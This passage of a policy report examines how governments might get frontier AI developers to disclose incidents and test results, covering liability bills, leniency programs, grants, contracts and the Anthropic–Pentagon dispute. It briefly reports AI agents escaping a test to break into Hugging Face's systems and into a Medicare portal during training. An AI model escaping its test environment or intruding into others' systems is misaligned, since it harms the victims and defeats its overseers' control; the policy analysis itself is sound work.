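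Illinois considered a much simpler exchange in 2026. Under SB 3444, a frontier developer would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February, and it was still in committee in April, according to PPC Land (2026).

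OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Fortune (2026) that it set "a very weak requirement" in return for "near total protection". The bill has the flaw in the worked example, because immunity depends on publishing general reports rather than disclosing particular problems. A developer that published its reports and then hid an incident might keep its protection, unless a court decided that hiding it was part of a reckless failure that caused the harm.

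### Relief from state laws

OpenAI proposed a different bargain in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for the AI Action Plan. Companies would voluntarily share knowledge with the federal government and give it access to their models. In return, they would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, including rules on the security of frontier models.

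Relief from state law is valuable to a company that would otherwise have to follow many different sets of rules. But some of those rules require disclosure. California, for example, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks. If the federal government cancels such duties in return for voluntary cooperation, it could end up with less information than it has now, especially if developers later lose interest in cooperating.

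Legal protection gets developers to share safety information only if they have to cooperate to receive it, or if Congress makes disclosure compulsory at the same time. If Congress simply overrides state laws for the whole industry, a developer that shares nothing benefits as much as one that shares everything.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on AI. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also extend the 2015 Act through fiscal year 2035. A safety group objected that the plan did too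 little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The three-year limit would give Congress some leverage, since developers who wanted a renewal would have reason to show that the federal system was working. But as the repeated lapses of the 2015 Act show, Congress may let a protection expire because of an unrelated dispute, even when the companies have done what it wanted.

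Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill with stricter terms for AI companies. It would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on the companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

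### Whether immunity is worth the price

Supporters of legal protection argue that fear of discovery in lawsuits suppresses safety findings. It discourages testing and may also keep engineers from writing down flaws they suspect.

Critics reply that the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to be careful, and that immunity for the harm weakens that reason. A victim's lawyers can also obtain internal documents that no company would volunteer, and some of these become public at trial. A law that blocks the lawsuit removes that source of information. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The bill would give developers more to lose when a failure is discovered, but it might also make them more afraid to admit one.

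Another good argument from critics is that the RISE Act and the Illinois bill may give developers legal protection in exchange for documents the government would have received anyway. A developer could meet much of the Illinois requirement with the system cards it already publishes, and in return it would escape lawsuits over the worst harms its models might cause.

The supporters' argument is strongest for a much narrower protection, a privilege like the one for hospitals. If companies bury findings because they fear discovery, the privilege would address that directly, and victims could still sue. For AI, it would have to exclude the original logs and test records, because a company could otherwise hide evidence by attaching it to a report. Victims of an AI agent often have little other evidence, since the records of what the agent did and what instructions it received are usually on the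 developer's computers.

Congress could combine that privilege with the 2015 Act's immunity for sharing and its exemptions from public-records and antitrust law. Together they would remove most of the legal risk that telling the government adds, while leaving the developer liable for the damage itself. A developer that expects a very large lawsuit might still keep quiet, so Congress could also limit the damages a developer owes for a specific problem if it reported the problem before anyone else found out. Victims would then receive less money, in effect paying for the information, unless the government compensated them itself.

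## Reduced penalties for companies that report themselves

A regulator that can fine companies can encourage them to report their own violations by reducing the fines of those that do. Lawyers call this leniency, and it is worth only as much to a company as the penalty it removes. In the earlier example, reporting a problem cost the company 35, while concealing it cost 20 on average, given a one-in-five chance of exposure. Suppose the government adds a fine of 100 for the violation behind the problem. If companies that report still have to pay the fine, reporting costs 135 and concealing costs 40 on average, so the company has even more reason to conceal the problem. If the government forgives the fine for companies that report, reporting costs 35 again, which is less than the 40 for concealing, so the company reports.

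With these numbers, the fine has to exceed 75 before forgiving it changes the company's decision. Forgiving a fine of 1 achieves almost nothing.

American environmental and antitrust regulators have both offered leniency for decades, with very different results.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. EPA fines generally include one part that takes back what the company gained by breaking the law and a "gravity" part that punishes it according to how serious the violation was. Under the policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company meets nine conditions.

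The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, not through monitoring the law already required. It must tell the EPA in writing within 21 days, and before the agency or another regulator would probably have found out. It must also cooperate, keep the violation from happening again, and fix the problem, usually within 60 days. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm or broke an existing order.

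A company that meets every condition pays none of the gravity part. A company that meets every condition except the systematic audit, for example because it found its violation by chance, gets 75% off that part. The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, but it can still collect whatever they gained from the violation.

More than 10,000 organizations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities to the EPA since 1995, according to National Law Review. Between 1995 and 2020, the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, EHS Daily Advisor reported. The agency may have been generous, or companies with serious violations may have rarely applied.

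### Why companies confessed mostly to paperwork

The second explanation fits the early record better. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of disclosed violations, but only 17% of those in ordinary cases. The average fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 for disclosed violations and $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

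In March 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations that companies had disclosed. Of these, 511 came from the telephone company GTE's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

The structure of the discount may explain this pattern. A company that reports pays back only its gains, while a company that stays silent pays the full fine if the EPA catches it. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of getting caught is greater than the gains' share of the full fine, whatever the fine's size. GTE had gained only $52,264 from its violations, and the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so reporting made sense if GTE saw more than a 2% chance of getting caught. If a factory's savings from not installing pollution controls make up half of its fine, it gains from reporting only if the chance of getting caught is above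 50%.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly because they rarely knew how a fine was divided. In five of the seven other cases where they knew, the company's gains made up 2% or less of the fine. They offered other explanations. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak, and some companies may confess to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Lawsuits may matter too, since private citizens can sue over some environmental violations but generally not over a reporting failure that the company has already disclosed and corrected.

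The same formula would apply to an AI regulator that copied the policy. A developer that skips a required safety test to launch two months early gains two months of sales, while one that files a form late gains very little. If the regulator forgives only the punitive part of its fines, developers will mainly report late forms. Letting them also keep the two months of sales would make skipping the test profitable.

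Reports of paperwork violations could still be useful to the government. Firefighters, for example, need to know which buildings contain sulfuric acid. Similarly, if an AI developer admits that it failed to report an incident, the government learns about the incident.

The pattern seems to have lasted. In a later breakdown in National Law Review, about 55% of disclosed violations fell under the federal law that requires companies to report hazardous chemicals, compared with 72% in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data.

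### Inspections before and after a confession

Leniency should work better when companies expect to be inspected, and there is some evidence that it does. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. But the companies in the comparison group had already attracted regulators' attention, which would make an effect of inspections hard to see, so Short and Toffel's result is probably the better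 guide.

Companies that reported their own violations also seem to have behaved better afterwards. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with more than 19,000 that had not, matching them on industry and on their record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After disclosure, accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7.

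Regulators also made 17% fewer inspections of facilities that disclosed, although the EPA had never promised this. At facilities with clean recent records, releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations showed no clear change in either. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

That conclusion is plausible, but the facilities reported their own releases, and a facility that gets fewer inspections may also report less carefully. Companies that chose to disclose may have been planning to improve anyway, and matching on past records cannot rule that out.

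A company deciding whether to report itself may care less about the average effect on inspections than about its own regulator's attitude. A former EPA attorney told one of the researchers that the agency tended to see a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, but another said he would be more suspicious. An AI developer with unreported near misses in its logs would worry about getting an inspector who became more suspicious after a disclosure.

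### Cartels and the race to be first

Leniency has uncovered much more serious wrongdoing in antitrust. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Managers can go to prison for this in the United States, so leniency is very valuable.

The Justice Department has had a leniency program for companies in cartels since 1978, but at first prosecutors could refuse a company that confessed, and few applied. In 1993 the department made amnesty automatic for the first cartel member to report before an investigation began, if it met the program's conditions. It also let companies apply after an investigation had started, and protected employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

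More applications do not prove that there are fewer cartels, since nobody can count the secret ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead tested for changes in the number of cartels discovered, using all the indictments and information reports that the department issued over 20 years. If leniency helps prosecutors find cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the change. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall, because there are fewer to find. The results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence, though other changes in enforcement in the same years could have contributed.

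Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Data from 1990 to 2003 do not show that the European Commission's first leniency program, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder. However, the data end too early to test the important changes the Commission made in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, although in some experiments the remaining cartels charge higher prices. Spagnolo called the empirical and experimental evidence "scarce" in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*.

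A regulator busy handling self-reports may also do less investigating of its own. Companies would then have less to fear from staying silent, and might stop reporting themselves.

The 1993 rules reward only the first company to report, so companies race to be first. If we add a fine of 50 to the worked example, and the government forgives it for the first company to report, exposure costs a silent company 150 instead of 100. When no other company knows its secret, a company has a one-in-five chance of exposure, so silence costs it 30 on average. Reporting costs 35, so the company stays silent.

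Now suppose a second company also knows the secret, and the first company thinks there is a 10% chance that the second will report it. The chance of exposure rises from 20% to 28%, and the expected cost of silence rises from 30 to 42, so the first company is now better off reporting. Even a 5% chance would be enough, because silence would then cost 36. The second company can make the same calculation, and each becomes more likely to report because it fears that the other will.

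A polluter usually has no such partner. This may be one reason companies used the Audit Policy to report missing forms, while they used antitrust leniency to report cartels. The threat of prison is surely another reason.

The first company to report a cartel still has to compensate its victims. Cartel victims in the United States can normally collect three times their losses, but a 2004 law, ACPERA, reduces this for a company that wins leniency and helps the victims with their case. Some specialists thought the system was no longer working well. Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency* (2019) included one article titled "Why ACPERA isn't Working and How to Fix it" and another that called for a "renaissance" of the corporate leniency policy. Forgiving a fine may not persuade a company to report if it fears a lawsuit most, as many AI developers do.

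### Few AI fines are worth forgiving

Regulators can offer leniency only when a company has broken a rule and faces a penalty for it, and AI law often provides neither the rule nor the penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 19 of the 27 provisions it examined state no consequence for failing to report a serious incident. None of the legal instruments it covered imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. If a developer doesn't report one, a regulator therefore has no fine to reduce, unless the event broke some other law.

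Developers can usually keep most evaluation results and model internals private without breaking any law, so leniency gives them little reason to disclose this information. Leniency could lead them to disclose a bad result if the law required them to run the test or describe its outcome truthfully, because hiding the result would then be a violation.

California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its AI safety law. If the worked example is in millions of dollars, forgiveness starts to matter only for fines above $75 million. Fines for many violations would add up, but a single incident might involve only one or two.

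The EU's AI Act has much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could owe up to €600 million.

But the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not clearly offer these developers lower fines for reporting their own violations. Under Article 99, which covers most other companies subject to the Act, national authorities must consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the violation itself. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, does not mention self-reporting. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the developer made, including under a code of practice. The Commission could still reduce a fine for self-reporting,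 but a developer could not know in advance by how much.

That uncertainty can make reporting more expensive than concealing. If a company expects only an even chance that the regulator will forgive a fine of 100, reporting costs 85 on average and concealing costs 40. The American antitrust program became popular after prosecutors gave up much of their discretion. The Commission could follow that example by publishing a fixed discount for developers that report a violation before anyone else finds it.

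Developers may also break older laws that have substantial penalties. If an AI agent takes personal data, for example, its developer may have to answer to a data-protection regulator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes what appears to be the policy of Britain's data-protection regulator. The passage mentions self-reporting, cooperation and safeguards, and says organizations "can expect us to take these into account". Again, it doesn't say how much the penalty would be reduced.

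*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also argues that regulators find it difficult to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures, since no system of governance can prevent every failure. Mild penalties are fair to developers that took reasonable care, but a developer that already expects one for an honest accident has little to gain from leniency for reporting it. A regulator could address this by keeping penalties low for accidents and high for concealing them.

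### Who could report before the developer does

A frontier developer that discovers a break-in by its own AI agent has no accomplice who could report it to the regulator first. But other people may know about it, and some may have reasons to report it.

Employees are the most obvious candidates, because several of them have probably read the agent's logs. In the worked example, a 10% chance that one of them will talk has the same effect as a 10% chance that a cartel partner will. But while a cartel manager can avoid prison by confessing, an engineer who did nothing wrong has no penalty to escape and may lose their job by talking.

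A reward could make up for this. Spagnolo discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard evidence of an undetected cartel. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests bounties for whistleblowers who know that a company has left out or misrepresented something important in an audit. If fines fund the rewards, though, small fines also mean small rewards.

Outside auditors and researchers may also discover a developer's secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors to protect them. An auditor might otherwise fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical report, and a researcher might fear losing access to the model. The protection would cover people who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of it without waiting for a law, by promising not to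 retaliate. These safe harbors would make exposure more likely and so give the developer more reason to report first, though they would not excuse it from any penalties.

The same work warns that broad legal protection for developers in return for a shallow audit by an unqualified auditor would give them "something for nothing" and leave almost everyone else worse off. It argues that the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even with the best available practices. But in many of the incidents that governments most want to hear about, the developer's own agent did the damage.

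The victim of a hack has the least reason to stay quiet about it, and a developer can try to report first only if it knows that its agent is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), OpenAI recognized the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A reduced penalty for reporting first therefore could not have sped up OpenAI's report.

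The Medicare breach was different because OpenAI found it before the victim did. OpenAI waited four weeks, so it would still have missed a 21-day deadline like the Audit Policy's, but a developer that knew it would lose a large penalty reduction by missing the deadline might have reported the breach sooner.

A race to report first can make companies distrust one another. Antitrust prosecutors want that distrust among cartel members, but governments want AI developers to share warnings with their testers, customers and rivals. A developer may show an outside tester less if it expects the tester to try to reach the regulator first. Rewarding employees for reporting problems could similarly discourage managers from discussing failures openly. One compromise would be to pay an employee only if the company had known about the problem for several weeks and failed to report it.

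Regulators can also put pressure on a developer even when nobody else can expose it. Under a practice called "leniency plus", American prosecutors reduce a company's penalty for one cartel if it reveals another. An AI regulator investigating one break-in could likewise offer a smaller fine in return for a full account of any others. This would give the developer a reason to search its old logs before the investigators did.

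## Compute, funding and government contracts

A government that has no fine to waive can still offer a developer money, computing power or contracts. In the earlier worked example, reporting a problem cost the company 15 more than concealing it, so a payment of 20 for reporting would change its decision. Most offers governments have made so far would not change a developer's decision, because they are tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends and the recipient usually keeps the money whether or not it discloses anything damaging.

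### Grants that developers help to fund

Britain's Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. In its first round it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. When the project started, DIGIT reported that it also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

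The project's money goes to outside researchers, and Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, announced that two of its fellows were among the recipients. The funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, some of which have confidential information that governments want. Amii's description of the project mentions no requirement that funders or recipients give the government incident reports or test results.

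The grants would be too small to influence a frontier developer anyway. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune in October. At that rate, Alphabet spends as much as the largest grant in a little over three minutes and as much as the whole first round in about an hour and a half. Much of the spending is unrelated to Google DeepMind's models, but even 1% of it is more than 50 times the first round.

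A university group that cannot afford large experiments will value £1 million much more. It has no frontier model of its own to disclose information about, but it may find and publish a flaw in someone else's. The best argument for using such grants to encourage disclosure is probably that they make flaws more likely to be exposed, although their main purpose is to produce research.

Public computing programs work similarly. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers and educators access to computers, data and models. Users may have to report how they use their computing time, but a frontier developer with its own data centers has little reason to apply.

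Britain also signed memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The memorandums offer the companies a closer relationship with a government that wants to use AI in public services, and OpenAI's also covers possible investment in data centers. In return, the government hopes to get technical information for UK AISI. The memorandums are not legally binding, so a company that shared less than expected would lose the government's goodwill but no money.

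### A tax credit for safety research

In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit that would come closer to paying for disclosure. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give companies a 25% credit for research on AI safety and security, provided they spent more on it than in the previous year. Companies would have to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how they assess and manage risks.

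Suppose a developer raises its spending on this research from $100 million to $120 million. The credit is worth $30 million if it applies to all the spending, but only $5 million if it applies to the increase. The two-page proposal does not specify which. If the worked example is in millions of dollars, the larger credit would be enough to make the company report its problem, but only if the credit depended on reporting.

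To claim the credit under the proposal, companies would have to publish their research findings, but they would not have to tell the government about incidents. A developer could claim the credit for a study of how to make models refuse dangerous requests and still not report an agent that had broken into a hospital's computer systems.

The proposal cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 and found after the launch that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. A tax credit might have paid for more careful tests, but a routine pre-launch test might not count as research that the company had to publish. An ordinary tax credit also does little for a company that owes no tax.

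### How a contract can require disclosure

Governments have more to offer as customers. A large contract brings in revenue for years and may reassure other buyers. The government can make disclosure a condition at several stages of contracting.

| Role of disclosure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of bidding | Only companies that hand over their safeguard test results may bid | A company with bad results can stay out |
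| Scoring advantage | Bidders that share more results get extra points | A lower price or a better model can outweigh the points |
| Continuing duty | The winner must report incidents until the contract ends | The government may never learn of a missing report |

A condition of bidding works best for obtaining evaluation results, which exist before the sale. Incidents mostly happen afterward, so reporting them has to be a continuing duty. Developers will resist handing over model internals on any of these terms, though a military customer that runs a model on its own classified network may need a copy of the weights.

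Suppose the company in the worked example has a government contract worth 100 to it, which it will lose if a concealed problem comes out. Exposure now costs it 200 instead of 100, so concealment costs 40 on average. Reporting still costs 35, so the company reports.

But the government might also cancel the contract after an honest report. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of this, reporting costs 45 and the company keeps quiet. The contract encourages reporting only if the chance is below 5%. A buyer that punishes companies for reporting problems will therefore receive fewer reports, even if the contract requires them.

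Contracts also tend to cover only what the government buys. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during internal training and evaluation, so a standard clause in a contract for ChatGPT would probably not have applied. A government could require developers to report every serious incident involving any of their models, but some might then charge more or decline to bid.

### The Pentagon's 72-hour rule

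American defense contractors already have a continuing duty to report cyber incidents to the government. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts gives a company 72 hours after discovering an incident to report it, if it affects sensitive military information or the systems that hold it. The company must also check what else the intruders reached, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, hand over any malicious software it isolates, and give Pentagon investigators access to its equipment if they ask. Subcontractors have the same duties.

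The Pentagon's rules are also meant to protect contractors that report honestly. Officials may not treat a report, by itself, as evidence that the contractor had inadequate security, and they must protect the company's proprietary information from unauthorized release. In the worked example, these protections lower the chance that the company will lose its contract because of a report.

Contractors' compliance is hard to measure because unreported incidents are mostly missing from the count. A 2014 Senate Armed Services Committee report found that hackers linked to China had broken into contractors that transport troops and equipment at least 20 times in a year. The military's transport command had learned of only two of the intrusions. The committee blamed gaps in the reporting requirements, among other things. The intrusions took place before the 72-hour deadline existed, so they are evidence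 that the Pentagon needed a clear reporting duty, but they don't show how well that duty works.

In a more recent case, the Justice Department announced in March 2025 that the defense contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle a fraud case involving its reports on its own security. The company had given itself a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. The company corrected the record almost a year after that, three months after receiving a subpoena.

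Such cases are possible because a contractor that lies to the government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. This is a much larger threat than most of the AI penalties described earlier. But somebody has to notice the lie, and in MORSECORP's case a whistleblower brought the lawsuit.

An AI version of the rule would need a clearer trigger. A contractor that finds an intrusion usually knows it is an incident, but engineers may disagree about whether an agent that ignored an instruction counts as a near miss. The reporting deadline also runs only from discovery, so the rule would not make a slow developer find its incidents sooner.

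### What federal AI buyers ask for now

American civilian agencies ask AI companies for much less. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying large language models to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad answers, and a model card or similar summary of the model's training, risks and test scores.

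Frontier developers publish most of these documents anyway, so the rule probably reveals little new information. It is meant to keep political bias out of the models the government uses, and it does not require vendors to report near misses or unpublished tests of dangerous abilities. The executive order behind it also directed agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The Pentagon has learned more about AI models by buying them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The government therefore got its own evaluation results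 and did not have to persuade Anthropic to report them.

In January 2026, however, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The term concerns what the military may do with a model. Developers probably learned more about government contracts from the dispute it led to than from any disclosure rule.

### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

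American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to remove most but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI made possible. He said the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

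Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

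On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The government based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, questioned the use of its technology during one, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In May a government lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court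 arguments* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It argued that Congress had written these laws for hostile saboteurs, and that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs.

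The two courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also found the label hard to reconcile with the government's behavior. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

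The ruling left the label under the other law in place. Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

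The majority decided that the law does not require bad intent, so a company's actions can make it a risk whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis of the ruling by the technology trade association CCIA.

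On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

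### The price of depending on one buyer

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement over two years. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the label. One partner switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

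Anthropic based its revenue estimate on the broadest version of the ban, and it had a reason to make the damage sound severe. The Justice Department said in court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the customers who called Anthropic in March could not have known how narrow the ban would be.

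A developer could conclude that a small government contract can expose it to a large loss, so it might prefer to avoid such contracts or keep them a small part of its business. Keeping them small may not be enough, since the threat worked mainly through Anthropic's other customers. Rivals also weaken a company's position. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

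More worryingly, the appeals court's ruling might lead companies to write less about their models' limits when a military customer is likely to see it. The Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for reporting a flaw, but Amodei's emails did explain where a model is unreliable, which is information governments want from developers. He offered it to justify restrictions that the Pentagon rejected, and the court then counted Claude's refusals as part of the risk. The 38 AI employees who supported Anthropic in court warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology.

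So far the evidence suggests the opposite, at least for Anthropic. Only weeks after the designation, the company briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could use it, and it later gave government partners access. Other developers also cooperated. In May, sources at leading AI companies said the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Fear of a powerful buyer may therefore increase sharing, although a frightened company is likely to start with information that pleases the buyer.

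Mythos also gave Anthropic some leverage with the government. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it, and Axios reported that the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation. The government wanted the model for its capabilities, so a developer with a less capable model would have had less protection, regardless of what it had disclosed.

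### What government approval is worth

Developers may also share information because they hope a government's approval will help them sell their models. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of powerful models before release. After the review, there is a period in which only organizations chosen with the government's help, called trusted partners, can use the models. A developer that takes part might win customers who want early access, and it could tell everyone else that federal experts had examined its model.

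Two law firms warned that companies could lose out if they decline to take part in the voluntary measures in the new AI executive order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, wrote that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, noted that the order contains no penalty for refusing, but they expected commercial consequences. They added that voluntary terms often end up in purchasing standards and contracts.

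These are predictions. Neither firm names a developer that lost a contract because it refused a review, and both wrote before the government had worked out the order's details. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes several technology executives who expect something similar. One said a federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement", and another said participation could become an unofficial requirement. Most of the executives run companies that sell security or AI products, and none describes a purchase that depended on a review.

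The prediction has a precedent in FedRAMP, the government's security authorization for cloud services, which TechTarget cites as a standard that has become important in technology purchasing. But FedRAMP authorization gives buyers a definite result they can check. CAISI's findings are mostly unpublished, so a developer can advertise that its model was tested but usually cannot show how well the model did. If every frontier developer takes part, advertising the test also won't distinguish one developer from another.

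Approval would probably be worth most to a small developer that few buyers have heard of. Such a company may also find approval hardest to get, because larger companies have bigger security teams and can more easily handle a delay of up to 30 days, as one of TechTarget's executives pointed out.

Trusted-partner status mainly rewards the organizations that get early access. Developers benefit indirectly by selling to them, which they can also do without the government. Anthropic was already giving selected organizations early access to Mythos before the order, and added roughly 150 more on the day Trump signed it. The government's involvement could even discourage some developers. Hayes and colleagues report a concern among policy analysts that officials could use their say over early access against companies that fall out of favor.

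Anthropic's experience is the best available test of whether cooperation protects a developer's government business. The president ordered every agency to drop Anthropic's products despite the company's record of cooperation with CAISI. A government could make its approval a more dependable reward for cooperation by writing it into purchasing rules, for example by giving a fixed number of points to any bidder that completes a review, whatever the review finds.

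## Reputation, public pledges and company ratings

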